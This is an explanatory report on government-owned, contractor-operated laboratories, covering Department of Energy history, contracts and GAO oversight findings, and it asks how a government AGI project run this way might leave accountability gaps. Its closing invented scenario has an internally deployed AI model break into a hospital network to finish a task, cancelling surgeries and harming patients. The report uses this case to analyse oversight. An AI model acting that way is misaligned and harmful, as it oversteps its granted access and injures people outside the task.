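# Government-owned, contractor-operated AGI projects and their accountability gaps

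## What a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory is

A government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory is owned and funded by the government, but a private company, university or consortium employs the staff and runs it. The United States built its first atomic bombs this way, and the Department of Energy still uses the arrangement at nearly all its national laboratories. Many proposals for a US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across almost all cognitive work, would also use it, with an AI company or a university-led consortium as the contractor.

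This arrangement is attractive because the government owns the result while the people who know how to do the work stay outside the civil service. But it also puts ownership, knowledge and daily control in different hands, so it can be hard to establish who should answer for a failure. Contractors have run nuclear sites this way for some eighty years, and those sites are the best evidence available on how an AGI project of the same design might work.

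### The contract and its neighbors

The Department of Energy uses a special federal contract for this arrangement, called a management and operating contract. The Department of Energy (2007) describes it as an agreement under which an outside body operates, on the government's behalf, an establishment for research, development, special production or testing. The government must own or control the establishment, which must work wholly or mainly on the agency's major programs. The work is normally long-term and largely separate from the contractor's other business. No other federal agency uses this type of contract.

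A contractor-operated laboratory is easy to confuse with a government-run one, where federal employees do the work. The National Energy Technology Laboratory is the only government-run laboratory among the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, according to Wikipedia's *United States Department of Energy national laboratories*.

A contractor-owned plant does government work on private property. During the Second World War, the chemical company DuPont turned uranium ore into metal for the bomb project at its own works in Deepwater, New Jersey, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*. The owner of such a plant bears more of the financial risk than the operator of a government-owned one. The Atomic Energy Commission (1951), the civilian agency that took over the bomb program in 1947, told Congress that it bought uranium concentrate from private mills at a negotiated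 price. The owners had paid most of the cost of refitting those mills, and they could earn more by running them better. At plants the commission owned, it reimbursed the operator's costs, so the operator had much less of its own money at stake.

Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) overlap with GOCO laboratories, and people often use the two terms as synonyms. An FFRDC is a privately run body that meets a long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2020) treats all such centers as a special type of GOCO. In practice, FFRDC status describes a relationship with an agency, and a management and operating contract is one legal way to set up that relationship. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has both, according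 to the Department of Energy's contract with the University of California. Lincoln Laboratory is an FFRDC (Congressional Research Service, 2016) but has no management and operating contract because it belongs to the Defense Department's system. The Pantex plant in Texas, where contractors assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons, has a management and operating contract but is not an FFRDC.

A government corporation is a state-owned company, created by Congress, that hires its own staff and runs its own plant without an outside operator. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, is the best-known American example. By January 1951 it had agreed to supply half the power for a new uranium plant near Paducah, Kentucky, which the chemical company Union Carbide was to run as a GOCO site.

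### The wartime contracts

In 1942, the physicists and industrial engineers whom the bomb project needed worked outside the federal government. The Army's Manhattan Engineer District managed the project, and universities and companies supplied the people.

In February 1943, General Leslie Groves, the officer in charge, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer met the University of California's Robert Underhill to negotiate a contract for the university to run Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the atomic bomb. By then they had already picked the site, the equipment and many of the staff. Seidel (1992), in *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense*, infers that the contract was an afterthought. It was also a compromise, because Groves wanted a military laboratory but some of the scientists he needed would work only for a civilian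 one, and a university employer made recruiting easier. Groves agreed to civilian status for the first phase and planned to commission the scientific staff as officers in a later phase, no earlier than January 1944.

The initial proposal covered seven months of "certain investigations" under Oppenheimer, at a cost of $150,000. Neither Underhill nor the Regents, the university's governing board, knew what the investigations were for. Underhill heard only that the project would never employ more than 250 people, but by 1951 the town that served the laboratory had 11,500 residents.

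DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, knew much more about its task and negotiated harder. Groves told the company in October 1942 that no other firm could do the job. DuPont's engineers reviewed the research for a week and judged the odds of regular production by 1945 to be poor, even on favorable assumptions. The company still accepted, but insisted on complete control of the work. It took a fee of one dollar because its leaders feared a repeat of the war-profiteering accusations that followed the First World War. The government kept all patent rights and promised to cover any losses or liabilities.

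Union Carbide ran government plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium. By 1951 its contract covered the national laboratory and the gaseous diffusion plant, which separated the isotope needed for weapons. How much a contractor ran varied from site to site. At Hanford, General Electric, which had replaced DuPont, also managed a town of 22,000 people, including its shops and bus lines, while at Oak Ridge separate firms handled the town and the buses.

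Two of these three operators wanted to leave after the war. DuPont asked for a replacement in September 1945 and declined the Secretary of War's plea to stay past October 1946. According to Pelfrey (2018), in *History's Coils*, University of California president Robert Gordon Sproul said in 1946 that he would be very happy to be rid of "bomb making, plutonium, and New Mexico". But his university stayed, and it is still one of the parent organizations at Los Alamos. DuPont came back in 1950 to build and run the Savannah River Plant in South Carolina, after asking for full responsibility and a letter from President Truman confirming the project's importance. The government had chosen these contractors because almost nobody else could do the work, so it was in a weak position to dictate terms.

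### Why the Atomic Energy Commission kept its contractors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 allowed but did not require the new commission to hire operators for government plants. By its own account, the commission chose contractors because they were already running the plants capably in 1947, and switching to federal staff might have slowed or even stopped production, a risk it called "too grave to be accepted". On later projects it considered direct government operation several times and concluded each time that an experienced company would be faster and more efficient. It also hoped that companies that learned the technology under contract would one day allow the government to end its monopoly.

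Hiring was the other large consideration. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal limits on pay and recruitment mostly do not bind contractors. Davis, in *GOCO History in DOE*, writes that even in wartime the government probably would have found it nearly impossible to recruit the necessary managers, scientists and engineers as its own employees, and that trying would have slowed the work. He cites Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, which was operating within a year of the first meeting among the universities that wanted it.

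Contractor operation gave scientists some independence, but less than its defenders sometimes suggest. At one laboratory the commission promised long-term support, subject to available funds, for a group of senior scientists, some of whom could pursue basic research. In the same policy statement, it said that most of the work would be applied and that this applied work would follow the commission's priorities. Contractor operation mostly protected scientists' status as neither soldiers nor civil servants, which had mattered a good deal at Los Alamos in 1943.

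These reasons come from people who ran the system. Davis had been a senior official of both the commission and the Department of Energy, and the commission was defending its policy to Congress. Neither compares the contractor-operated laboratories with a federal laboratory doing similar work. The argument about hiring still looks strong, since the reluctance of particular scientists is on record, but there is much less evidence that contractors are more efficient.

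### The size of the system

Contractors run 16 of the 17 national laboratories. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (July 7, 2026) lists management and operating contracts at those 16 and at eight other sites, including weapons plants, the Strategic Petroleum Reserve and a nuclear waste repository. Battelle Memorial Institute, a nonprofit research organization in Ohio, is the operator or a parent of the operator at seven of the 16 laboratories. The table gives the operators of six large laboratories.

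| Laboratory | Operator | Parent organizations | Federal program office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Triad National Security | Battelle, University of California, Texas A&M University | National Nuclear Security Administration |
| Lawrence Livermore | Lawrence Livermore National Security | Bechtel National, University of California, Babcock & Wilcox, Amentum | National Nuclear Security Administration |
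| Sandia | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | Honeywell | National Nuclear Security Administration |
| Oak Ridge | UT-Battelle | University of Tennessee, Battelle | Office of Science |
| Argonne | UChicago Argonne | University of Chicago | Office of Science |
| Idaho | Battelle Energy Alliance | Battelle | Office of Nuclear Energy |

The contracts for Livermore and Argonne were due to end on September 30, 2026, so those two rows may already be out of date.

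In 2007, the department's management and operating contractors had about 100,000 employees, while the department had about 14,000 federal staff. These figures are old, so the ratio of roughly seven to one is only a rough guide. More recently, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the department's office for cleaning up contaminated nuclear sites has a contractor workforce of more than 25,000 (GAO, 2026). Most of that office's cleanup contracts, however, are not management and operating contracts.

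The share of the budget that goes through contractors depends on which contracts one counts. In fiscal year 2006, management and operating contracts took about $15 billion of the department's $25 billion, or 60%. In *Department of Energy's Contract Management for the National Nuclear Security Administration*, a summary archived in 2020, GAO put spending on all contracts at about 90% of annual appropriations. For fiscal year 2023, GAO (2024) counted $46.3 billion in contract obligations, of which $36.7 billion, or 79%, was for management and operating contracts. Their share of the whole budget would be lower.

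### The parties

Authority over a site starts with Congress, which appropriates the money and usually gives each management and operating contract its own line in the department's budget. The Secretary of Energy must personally authorize the use of such a contract. A program office under the Secretary decides what work the site will do. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a part of the department with its own administrator, fills this role for nuclear weapons work, and the Office of Science fills it for ten of the laboratories.

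A contracting officer, the federal official with legal power to sign and change the contract, represents the government in dealings with the operator. A small federal staff at the site, called the field office, oversees the operator day to day.

The private operator is often a company that exists only to hold one contract. The department generally requires this, partly to control conflicts of interest and the flow of sensitive information. It also asks the parent companies to guarantee the operator's performance. Subcontractors do much of the construction and specialist work.

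In March 2026, for example, the Department of Energy chose SURATech to run the Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility, a physics laboratory in Virginia with about 759 employees and an annual budget of about $238 million. The department's *Energy Department Awards New Contract to Manage and Operate Thomas Jefferson National* (2026) lists SURATech's two members, a university association and Virginia Tech, and four major subcontractors, including Honeywell. The federal government owns the 169-acre site. When an operator changes, most of the workforce stays, and the new company takes over the management and the contract.

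### Accountability and the principal-agent problem

In this report, a person or organization is accountable for a decision if they must explain it to a body that can demand the facts and judge the answer, and if they face consequences for a bad decision, such as losing money, a contract or a job. An accountability gap is a decision or harm for which no one is accountable in this sense.

The wartime contracts already separated responsibility for the work from the ability to explain it. The Regents of the University of California were formally responsible for a laboratory whose purpose they did not know. DuPont could have explained Hanford in detail, but the government had agreed to absorb its losses. Wartime secrecy and urgency account for both arrangements, and it is hard to say that Groves should have held out for better terms. But an AGI project could well begin under similar pressure.

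Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal hires an agent to act on its behalf, but the agent knows more about the work and wants somewhat different things. A car owner who pays a garage to replace the brakes usually cannot tell whether they needed replacing. The owner can get a second opinion, pay in a way that rewards honest work, or threaten to go elsewhere, but each of these takes money or effort and works imperfectly.

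The principal-agent problem is severe in a GOCO laboratory because the government hires the operator for knowledge the government lacks. Information can also be lost at every link in the chain of principals and agents that runs from Congress down to the subcontractors. A government-run laboratory would still have the problem, since federal staff are also agents with careers and budgets to protect, but the chain would have one fewer link and the laboratory's managers would answer directly to the department.

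Calling these operators "agents" can be misleading, because they do not fit neatly into the legal category of someone whose acts bind the person they act for. In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), the Supreme Court found that standard agency terms could hardly describe the relationship, since contractors worked under general government direction but had "substantial autonomy" in operations and purchasing.

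### Terms from AI

Contractor-run laboratories already work with AI. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026), in July 2026 the department selected Prometheus, a project that includes the Idaho, Oak Ridge, Argonne and Sandia laboratories, for $60 million over three years to apply AI to the design, licensing and construction of nuclear reactors. Prometheus uses AI as a tool for a particular field, whereas an AGI project's product would be the AI system itself.

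Such a system is a model, and what it has learned is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, although running a large model takes powerful computers. A training run is the computation that produces the weights. Many thousands of specialized chips may run for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers until the model performs well on the tasks its developers have set. The model's abilities can be hard to predict, and developers test for them during and after the run.

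Deployment means putting a trained model to use. The public tends to notice when a developer releases a model to customers, but the developer can also deploy one internally, to write software or do research, without anyone outside knowing.

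## Proposals to build AGI through contractors

Most proposals for a US government AGI project would leave the technical work to private companies, but they are much less specific about who would own the data center, the chips and the weights, or who would answer for decisions about them. Some come close to describing a GOCO laboratory, while others would have the government buy AI from private companies, invest alongside them or give them orders.

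### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

The most prominent official proposal is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress created this advisory body in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI.

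The commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, with money for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also recommended that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which puts government orders ahead of a supplier's other business. The contracting authority matters because agencies usually depend on Congress for new money each year, while a large data center takes several years to plan, build and pay for. A company would be reluctant to build one for a customer that could promise only one year of funding.

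The recommendation doesn't specify who would own the facilities and the model weights, which agency would run the program, or who would be accountable for a failure. The comparison with the Manhattan Project doesn't settle these questions, because the wartime project used both government-owned and contractor-owned plants. A program that only bought models and computing time from private companies would fit the commission's wording about as well as a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory.

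Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted such a program a few months earlier in "The Project," chapter IV of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading AI companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. He offered this mainly as a forecast, though he also argued that no other approach was sane.

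Aschenbrenner expected something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, in which the government would not necessarily employ the researchers. It might be a joint venture between the large cloud companies, the AI companies and the government. He noted that Boeing can sell stealth fighters only to the government but is free to sell civilian jets, and he expected AI companies to pursue civilian uses too once the most dangerous period had passed. The companies would therefore keep a commercial stake in the technology, unlike DuPont at Hanford.

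Accountability was one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a government project. He argued that no chief executive should have sole command of a system as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that courts, elections and military norms have a much longer record of restraining power than the boards of AI companies do. But a joint venture is poorly suited to providing that accountability. The government would be one owner among several, and without a majority or a veto it might not be able to overrule the others. Aschenbrenner left the details to be worked out later.

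By May 21, 2026, little of the political part of Aschenbrenner's forecast had happened. Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that there had been no voluntary merger of AI companies, no trillions from Congress and no use of emergency production powers for such a project. Some of the deadlines run to 2027 or 2028, so the forecast could still come true.

### Public-private partnerships

Harris and Harris (2025) come closest to proposing a GOCO project in *America's Superintelligence Project*. The two researchers, from the firm Gladstone AI, spent a year on the question and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and data center builders. They concluded that if a single department oversaw a national project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy. The department has little experience with the kind of supercomputers used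 to train modern AI, but it knows other supercomputers well and has long experience with infrastructure, security and nuclear nonproliferation.

Most of the energy, defense and security specialists Harris and Harris spoke to, including some inside the government, did not think the government could run an AGI project well from day to day. These specialists argued that AI changes too fast and that the work needs quick, confident commitments of money and talent. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the government to general supervision, plus close monitoring of security, the chain of command and researchers' ability to control the AI. The Atomic Energy Commission defended its contractors in much the same way, and in both cases the evidence is informed opinion.

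In a footnote, Harris and Harris suggest that the department could sponsor a group of FFRDCs to oversee the project. That might bring in technical staff whom the department could not hire directly. But one set of privately run organizations would then be supervising another, and the department would rely on the FFRDCs to learn what the project's contractors were doing.

Their funding plan departs further from the GOCO model. They cite a forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. They expect a secure national project to cost significantly more than that each year. Since Congress is unlikely to pay for all of it, they would let private investors earn a return on some of what the project produced. For example, if the project developed a model it could sell securely, the profits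 could go to the original investors.

The government would pay directly for security, oversight and control of the AI, because investors have little reason to fund them. Harris and Harris would also like Congress to provide "no-year" money, which does not expire at the end of the fiscal year. They acknowledge that Congress dislikes such funding because it loses some of its power over the budget. The project would be more stable, but Congress, one of the bodies it answers to, would have less leverage over it.

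When Harris and Harris discuss who should "own" the project, they mostly mean which department should be responsible for it, and they do not settle who would have legal title to the data center, the chips or the weights. Legal title matters a good deal once outside investors have a claim on the profits. An agency that owned the weights outright could withhold a model it considered dangerous. Investors with a contractual right to a share of the sales would have a reason to contest that decision and perhaps grounds to seek compensation.

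One proposed response to the principal-agent problem is to let national security officials talk directly to technical researchers, including whistleblowers, without going through executives or policy staff. Its proponents had heard repeatedly that some AI companies filter what they tell the government. Direct access would give an agency a second source of information about its operator.

A partnership could also include other countries. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies join with private companies to carry out frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models. The joint project would concentrate these runs at facilities with extensive security controls. The partners would start with a pilot, increase their investment gradually and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Access to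 advanced chips would be the main incentive to join.

Belfield argues that such a project could be more legitimate, safer and less prone to misuse than one led by a single state or by large technology companies. He assumes that AI will keep improving mainly through larger and more expensive training runs, and says the proposal would be much less compelling otherwise. The operator would also answer to several governments. Each could demand explanations, but they might disagree about what the operator should do, and it could sometimes play one off against another. The term "public-private partnership" also leaves ownership open, since the facility could belong to the host government, the companies or a joint body.

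### Control without ownership

Cheng and Katzke (2024) expect the government to take control of AI companies gradually, without seizing them or buying them outright, in a process they call soft nationalization. As national security concerns grew, officials might begin by monitoring the companies more closely, then set security requirements for staff, restrict who could use the models, buy shares or take part in daily management. They consider a complete takeover unlikely, partly because frontier AI is so closely tied to the rest of the business at companies such as Google and Microsoft. They do not recommend any of these measures.

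The company would keep its facilities and weights and still employ the researchers, so this is not a GOCO arrangement. But the government could still make some of the most important decisions, such as whether a training run should go ahead. A critic of soft nationalization might reply that a sufficiently alarmed government would get around the legal and financial obstacles to a takeover. If so, the prediction depends mostly on how alarmed officials become, which is hard to forecast.

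The government can also compel production under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of their other work. Earlier in 2026, during a contract dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the act. Such an order leaves the factory or data center in private hands, but it can make it unclear who is responsible for what happens there. If a model built under orders caused harm, the company could say it had no choice about the project, and officials could say they had no part in the technical decisions.

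### How likely each arrangement is

The most detailed forecast is in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, which appeared around May 2025. It draws on a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. Participants assumed that someone in the United States had developed AIR-10, an AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, by the end of 2035. They then estimated the probability that a government-led project had built and acquired the first such system.

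The tenfold figure covers research on algorithms and model designs, but not work on better chips or the engineering of large training runs. In principle, one could test for a tenfold speedup by giving some research teams ten weeks without recent AI and others one week with the new system, then having judges compare the results without knowing which were which. A system could pass this test without matching people at almost all cognitive work, so AIR-10 might arrive before AGI.

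A project counted as government-led if the government decided when to start and stop developing the model, and if it acquired the finished model so that it could decide how to use it. The government did not have to own the building or the chips, and the company could keep its own copy of the model. The average estimate for any government-led project was 34%, divided as follows.

| Arrangement | What it means | Average estimate |
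|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more laboratories, public or private | 14% |
| Single contractor | One private company agrees to build the system in its own laboratory | 9% |
| Government laboratory | One government laboratory builds the system from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalization | A private company starts the work and a government laboratory finishes it | 4% |
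| Legal compulsion | The government forces one private company to build the system | 3% |

The 4% for a government laboratory includes laboratories run by contractors as well as those staffed by federal employees. The researchers counted any laboratory that a government agency mostly owned or whose management consisted mostly of officials. They gave Lawrence Livermore as an example, which is a GOCO laboratory, as Department of Energy laboratories normally are.

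The survey therefore gives no separate probability for a GOCO project. Such a project could fall under three categories (government laboratory, nationalization or consortium), which together account for 22 of the 34 percentage points. Some of those points must belong to other arrangements, such as a consortium of companies working in their own data centers. Participants expected the government to prefer less coercive options that let it draw on a wide range of private talent. This is a reason to expect contractors in some form.

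They also thought a government-led project was slightly more likely to come under a civilian department (54%) than under the military or an intelligence agency (46%). The choice of agency would affect the contract. The Pentagon could own a site and hire a company to run it, but not under a management and operating contract.

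## How responsibility is divided between agency and operator

A management and operating contract lets the agency set a laboratory's goals, budget and security rules, while the operator decides how to do the work. The agency can give directions through the contract, but often relies on the operator to tell it when something needs attention.

### One decision under Fermilab's contract

A private company, Fermi Forward Discovery Group, operates Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory (Fermilab), a government-owned physics laboratory in Illinois, for the Department of Energy's Office of Science. In July 2026 the department and the company amended their public contract to add a clause on research under the Genesis Mission, the department's program of AI projects. The clause, H.46 of the *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026), covers model weights as well as data and code.

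Suppose Fermilab wants to train a scientific model with a private partner under this program. The department sets the goal, issues the call for proposals, authorizes the work and ties its payments to milestones. It can also end the award and keep any money it has not yet paid.

The clause mostly covers data rights, foreign access and security, and leaves the scientific approach to the laboratory and its partner. They must also negotiate who gets the weights, in a separate agreement that allocates rights in whatever the project produces. The government receives a permanent license to use the data they deliver, sometimes with limits on disclosure for the first few years. So owning a laboratory does not automatically make the government the sole owner of a model trained there.

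Several steps require the contracting officer's approval. For example, the partner needs written permission before it transfers unpublished data to a company under Chinese or Russian control, and the laboratory needs a waiver to do any of the work abroad. If a security review finds a risk, the department can exclude a person, restrict access to data or reduce the project's scope, and nobody can appeal its decision on the review.

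These powers are strong, but they mostly concern who takes part and where the results go. The clause also exempts free licenses to the general public, so a partner might need permission to license its software to one Chinese-controlled company but not to release the same software as open source.

The department's standing orders, its internal rules on matters such as safety and project management, bind federal staff directly but apply to a private operator through its contract. Fermilab's contract lists them in an appendix. Changing the contract often requires both sides' consent, and Fermilab's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* records that the Genesis Mission clause was a change made by agreement. The clause does give the department one unilateral power, to add countries to the list of those it considers a risk.

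### Who pays for mistakes

The government reimburses the operator for its allowable costs. Broadly, a cost is allowable if it is reasonable, belongs to the work under the contract, and isn't ruled out by law or the contract's terms. A cost can be allowable even if the work fails. Suppose an operator buys a cooling system for $50 million, finds that it can't cool the next generation of chips, and spends another $50 million replacing it. The government pays for both systems unless the contracting officer decides the first purchase was careless enough to be unreasonable. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier would normally have to pay the second $50 million itself.

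The government accepts this risk because research is hard to price in advance. A company that had to promise a result at a fixed price would either refuse or add a large margin for the unknown. But as of March 2023, NNSA's 18 major construction projects were together at least $2.1 billion over budget and about ten years behind schedule, according to GAO's *High-Risk Series* (February 2025). Most of that came from a single uranium processing facility. GAO's total does not separate operators' mistakes from other causes, such as changes the agency asked for.

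Some costs stay with the operator. Federal procurement rules generally make a contractor pay its own fines for breaking the law, unless it was following specific terms of the contract or a contracting officer's written instructions. The contract with Fermilab's previous operator also barred affiliates of the operator's team from charging a profit on subcontracts without the contracting officer's approval. Such a rule would matter for an AI company whose parent sells cloud computing, because the company might otherwise buy from its parent at a markup and bill the government.

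The same contract required the operator to refund any advance fee it failed to earn. The two sides can revise the list of allowable costs during a contract, as they did at Fermilab in August 2026, according to Fermilab's *Modification No. 063*.

An operator that performs badly can lose part of its annual fee, but the fee is usually small compared with the budget it manages. This creates a moral hazard, where people take less care to avoid a loss because someone else will pay for it. Operators have other reasons to be careful, including their reputations and their hope of keeping the contract.

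### Oversight through the operator's own reports

Because the government pays for most mistakes, it needs to find out about them early. It relies partly on the contractor assurance system, which the operator uses to find, report and correct its own failures. Fermilab's contract makes the operator's board of directors responsible for this system. The operator must assess itself rigorously, bring in independent reviewers and correct bad trends before they become serious. The contracting officer approves the first description of the system and must have electronic access to its findings. The government may then adjust its level of oversight, depending on whether the officer thinks the system works.

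An agency has good reasons to let the operator oversee some of its own work. A small field office can't inspect everything, and the people running a process usually notice a fault first. However, an operator that appears to manage itself well may face less outside scrutiny, and the operator supplies much of the evidence for that judgment.

GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) examined how this worked under three contracts for cleaning up nuclear sites at Hanford, Idaho and Los Alamos, each worth between about $2 billion and $10 billion. GAO cautions that three cases cannot represent the whole department, but the assurance systems under these cleanup contracts have much the same elements as Fermilab's.

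The Hanford and Idaho field offices had declared their contractors' assurance systems effective, but neither had defined "effective" or said how it had tested for it. At Hanford, the contractor reviewed 33 serious problems and found that it had improperly closed and poorly documented 13 of them. At Los Alamos, where the field office reached no verdict, an internal review in 2023 found that staff were reluctant to record problems and that managers pressed them to rate problems as minor. That same year, the government's evaluation of the contractor's fee listed better participation in the assurance system as a strength.

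Officials told GAO that contractors have an interest in presenting favorable figures and may leave out unfavorable ones. A larger review in 2024 supports this concern. The department's Office of Enterprise Assessments, which is independent of the officials who manage the sites, examined about 4,000 safety issues at nine sites and found that contractors had managed a quarter of them inadequately. Four contractors had labeled hundreds of breaches of nuclear safety requirements as optional improvements or suggestions, and so addressed the breaches late or not at all.

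Some of the most damaging evidence came from the contractors, so self-reporting has some value. But the department failed to use information it already had. Between June 2024 and February 2025, the Idaho contractor recorded 15 events that put workers at risk of excessive radiation exposure. The contractor told GAO that it had reported them to the department's tracking system, and the field office said it had included them in a quarterly report to headquarters, but officials at headquarters didn't know about them. For 2024 and 2025, headquarters was tracking 64 issues across all its cleanup sites, none of them at Idaho, while the Hanford contractor alone had identified 2,734 issues in fiscal year 2024.

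Since 2020, headquarters has not carried out its planned assessments of how well field offices oversee contractors. GAO also found no specific penalty in the three contracts for running a poor assurance system, and contracting officers could not recall marking a contractor down for one. An outside safety board asked for clearer standards in 2022 and the department agreed, but in January 2026 headquarters officials knew of no concrete steps to write them.

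Oversight will probably depend more on operators' reports in the next few years, because the department has lost many of the people who could check them. The department's internal watchdog, the DOE Office of Inspector General (2025), reported that the department lost more than 3,500 staff in 2025. Its cleanup office shrank from 1,272 federal employees to 856 in two years, according to Nuclear News (2026), although it had estimated in 2023 that it needed 1,515. Officials said 59 positions especially important for safety were vacant in December 2025. The office has permission to hire 174 people, but some key jobs require a year or more of training.

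### The High-Risk List

These problems date back to at least 1990, when GAO put the department's contract management on its High-Risk List of government activities that are especially vulnerable to waste, fraud or mismanagement. GAO cited what it called a record of inadequate management and oversight of the department's contractors.

GAO has narrowed the entry over time. It removed the Office of Science in January 2009 after that office improved. In 2013 it limited the entry to the major contracts and projects of NNSA and the cleanup office, those worth $750 million or more.

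The Office of Science's removal from GAO's high-risk list is good evidence that contractor operation does not inevitably produce bad oversight, since its laboratories, including Fermilab, have the same kind of contract as NNSA's. But a national AGI project would be much more expensive than most science projects. It would be closer in size and urgency to the weapons and cleanup programs that GAO still considers high risk.

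In its February 2025 update, GAO left the overall rating unchanged from 2023. The cleanup office had improved in planning and monitoring, two of the five areas GAO assesses, and GAO said it might eventually remove that office from the list. NNSA still had trouble with its larger construction projects. The department had not yet carried out 179 of GAO's recommendations on the subject.

The area was still on the list in July 2026, when GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) asked the Secretary of Energy to act on 24 of the department's 270 open recommendations. The 270 cover every subject, so they are not comparable with the 179. The department had carried out 73% of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, compared with 77% for the government as a whole. This suggests that the department is only slightly worse than average at following GAO's advice.

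Most of the cleanup office's staff losses came after the 2025 rating, so its progress may not last. The department is also loosening some of its controls. Its rules for construction projects above $50 million require officials to approve each stage, with more senior officials deciding on more expensive projects. GAO reports that in March 2025 the Secretary of Energy ordered changes to reduce the burden of those rules on contractor-run laboratories. The changes may save time, but they could also leave officials with fewer chances to catch an operator's mistake before the government has paid for it.

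### The accountability-gap argument

Critics of contractor operation can put their case as a short argument.

1. The agency lacks the knowledge to judge the operator's methods.
2. The operator lacks the authority to set the goals.
3. After a failure, each can therefore truthfully point to a decision the other made.
4. So no one fully answers for the failure.

The claim about the agency's knowledge is truer of some offices than others. The cleanup office's vacancies support it, while the Office of Science's record suggests that a competent agency can oversee contractors reasonably well. The claim would probably be truer of AGI than of nuclear cleanup, because cleanup officials can draw on decades of experience with similar sites, while very few people inside or outside government know how to judge the safety of a new kind of AI system.

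The claim about the operator's authority is weaker. Operators influence the agency's goals by proposing projects and telling it what is feasible. GAO has examined how contractors at cleanup sites help define the "end state", the condition in which they will leave a site. An operator that helped write a goal can't easily disown it later, and neither can the agency that approved it.

An agency and its contractor can both contribute to a failure that is officially blamed on only one of them. At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a nuclear waste repository in New Mexico, costs rose and work fell behind after a contractor supervised its subcontractors poorly. The cleanup office's analysis of the causes did not mention that the office had hired an inexperienced contractor and failed to ensure it had enough support. GAO pointed this out, and the office has since begun revising its procedures so that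 it examines its own role.

But the conclusion doesn't follow from the first three steps. Two drivers can both be at fault for one crash, and a court can make both pay. The argument also needs the premise that no outside body can both find out what happened and impose consequences on both sides. GAO can examine the agency and the operator, but it can only make recommendations. Congress can cut budgets and question officials, but it depends on others for much of its information. The agency can penalize the operator, but it may have helped cause the failure it is judging.

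With that premise added, the argument supports the more modest conclusion that contractor operation gives each side a way to avoid part of the blame. This works best when the agency is short of expertise and no outsider investigates. The argument does not show that an accountability gap is unavoidable.

Defenders of contractor operation can reply that a written contract makes duties clearer than an internal bureaucracy. In a government-run laboratory, a manager's duties may depend on memos, custom and the wishes of the current boss. A contract names the official who can give approvals, lists the orders that apply and records when each change took effect. At Fermilab, the public can look up the rules on AI projects and see when the department added them.

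This is an advantage, but a written duty is clear only if the contract says what counts as fulfilling it. The cleanup contractors had a written duty to run an assurance system, but nobody had defined success. An Idaho official discussed the 15 radiation events with GAO as an example. One could call the system effective because it revealed the pattern, or ineffective because the problem happened 15 times first. Without an agreed definition, it would be hard to penalize the contractor for either the events or the delay.

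In August 2026, the department accepted GAO's recommendation to define effectiveness and set measurable criteria, so better drafting may solve part of the problem. Setting such criteria would be harder for AGI, because the parties would have to specify good performance for systems whose abilities they can't predict well. GAO's work also doesn't show that a government-run laboratory would do better, since it doesn't compare government-run and contractor-run laboratories.

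### An invented AGI laboratory

Suppose the Department of Energy owns an AGI laboratory, including the site, the chips and the model weights, and an AI company operates it under a five-year contract worth $10 billion a year. The company can earn an annual fee of up to 1% of that, or $100 million.

In the second year, the operator deploys a new model internally to write and test software, and gives it internet access so that it can download code. While trying to finish a difficult task, the model breaks into a hospital group's network and disables the system that schedules surgery. Hospitals cancel operations for three days, and some patients are harmed. The table shows who made the main decisions in this invented case and how each party could defend itself.

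| Decision | Who made it | What they could truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| Automate half of the laboratory's software work within a year | The department's program office | "We set a goal and left the method to the experts." |
| Deploy the model internally with internet access | The operator | "We could not have met the deadline without it." |
| Apply security orders written for ordinary computers | The department and the operator, in the contract | "Nobody had written better rules when we signed." |
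| Rate two earlier break-in attempts as minor | The operator's safety staff | "We used the rating scale in the approved assurance system." |
| Cut back inspections | The contracting officer, on the field office's advice | "The operator's reports showed no serious problem." |

Even if all of these statements were true, the contract would help an investigator by showing that the operator chose to give the model internet access and that the government chose to inspect less. The department owns the weights, so it could order the operator to shut the model down. But it would depend on the operator's staff to carry out the order and confirm that no copies were still running.

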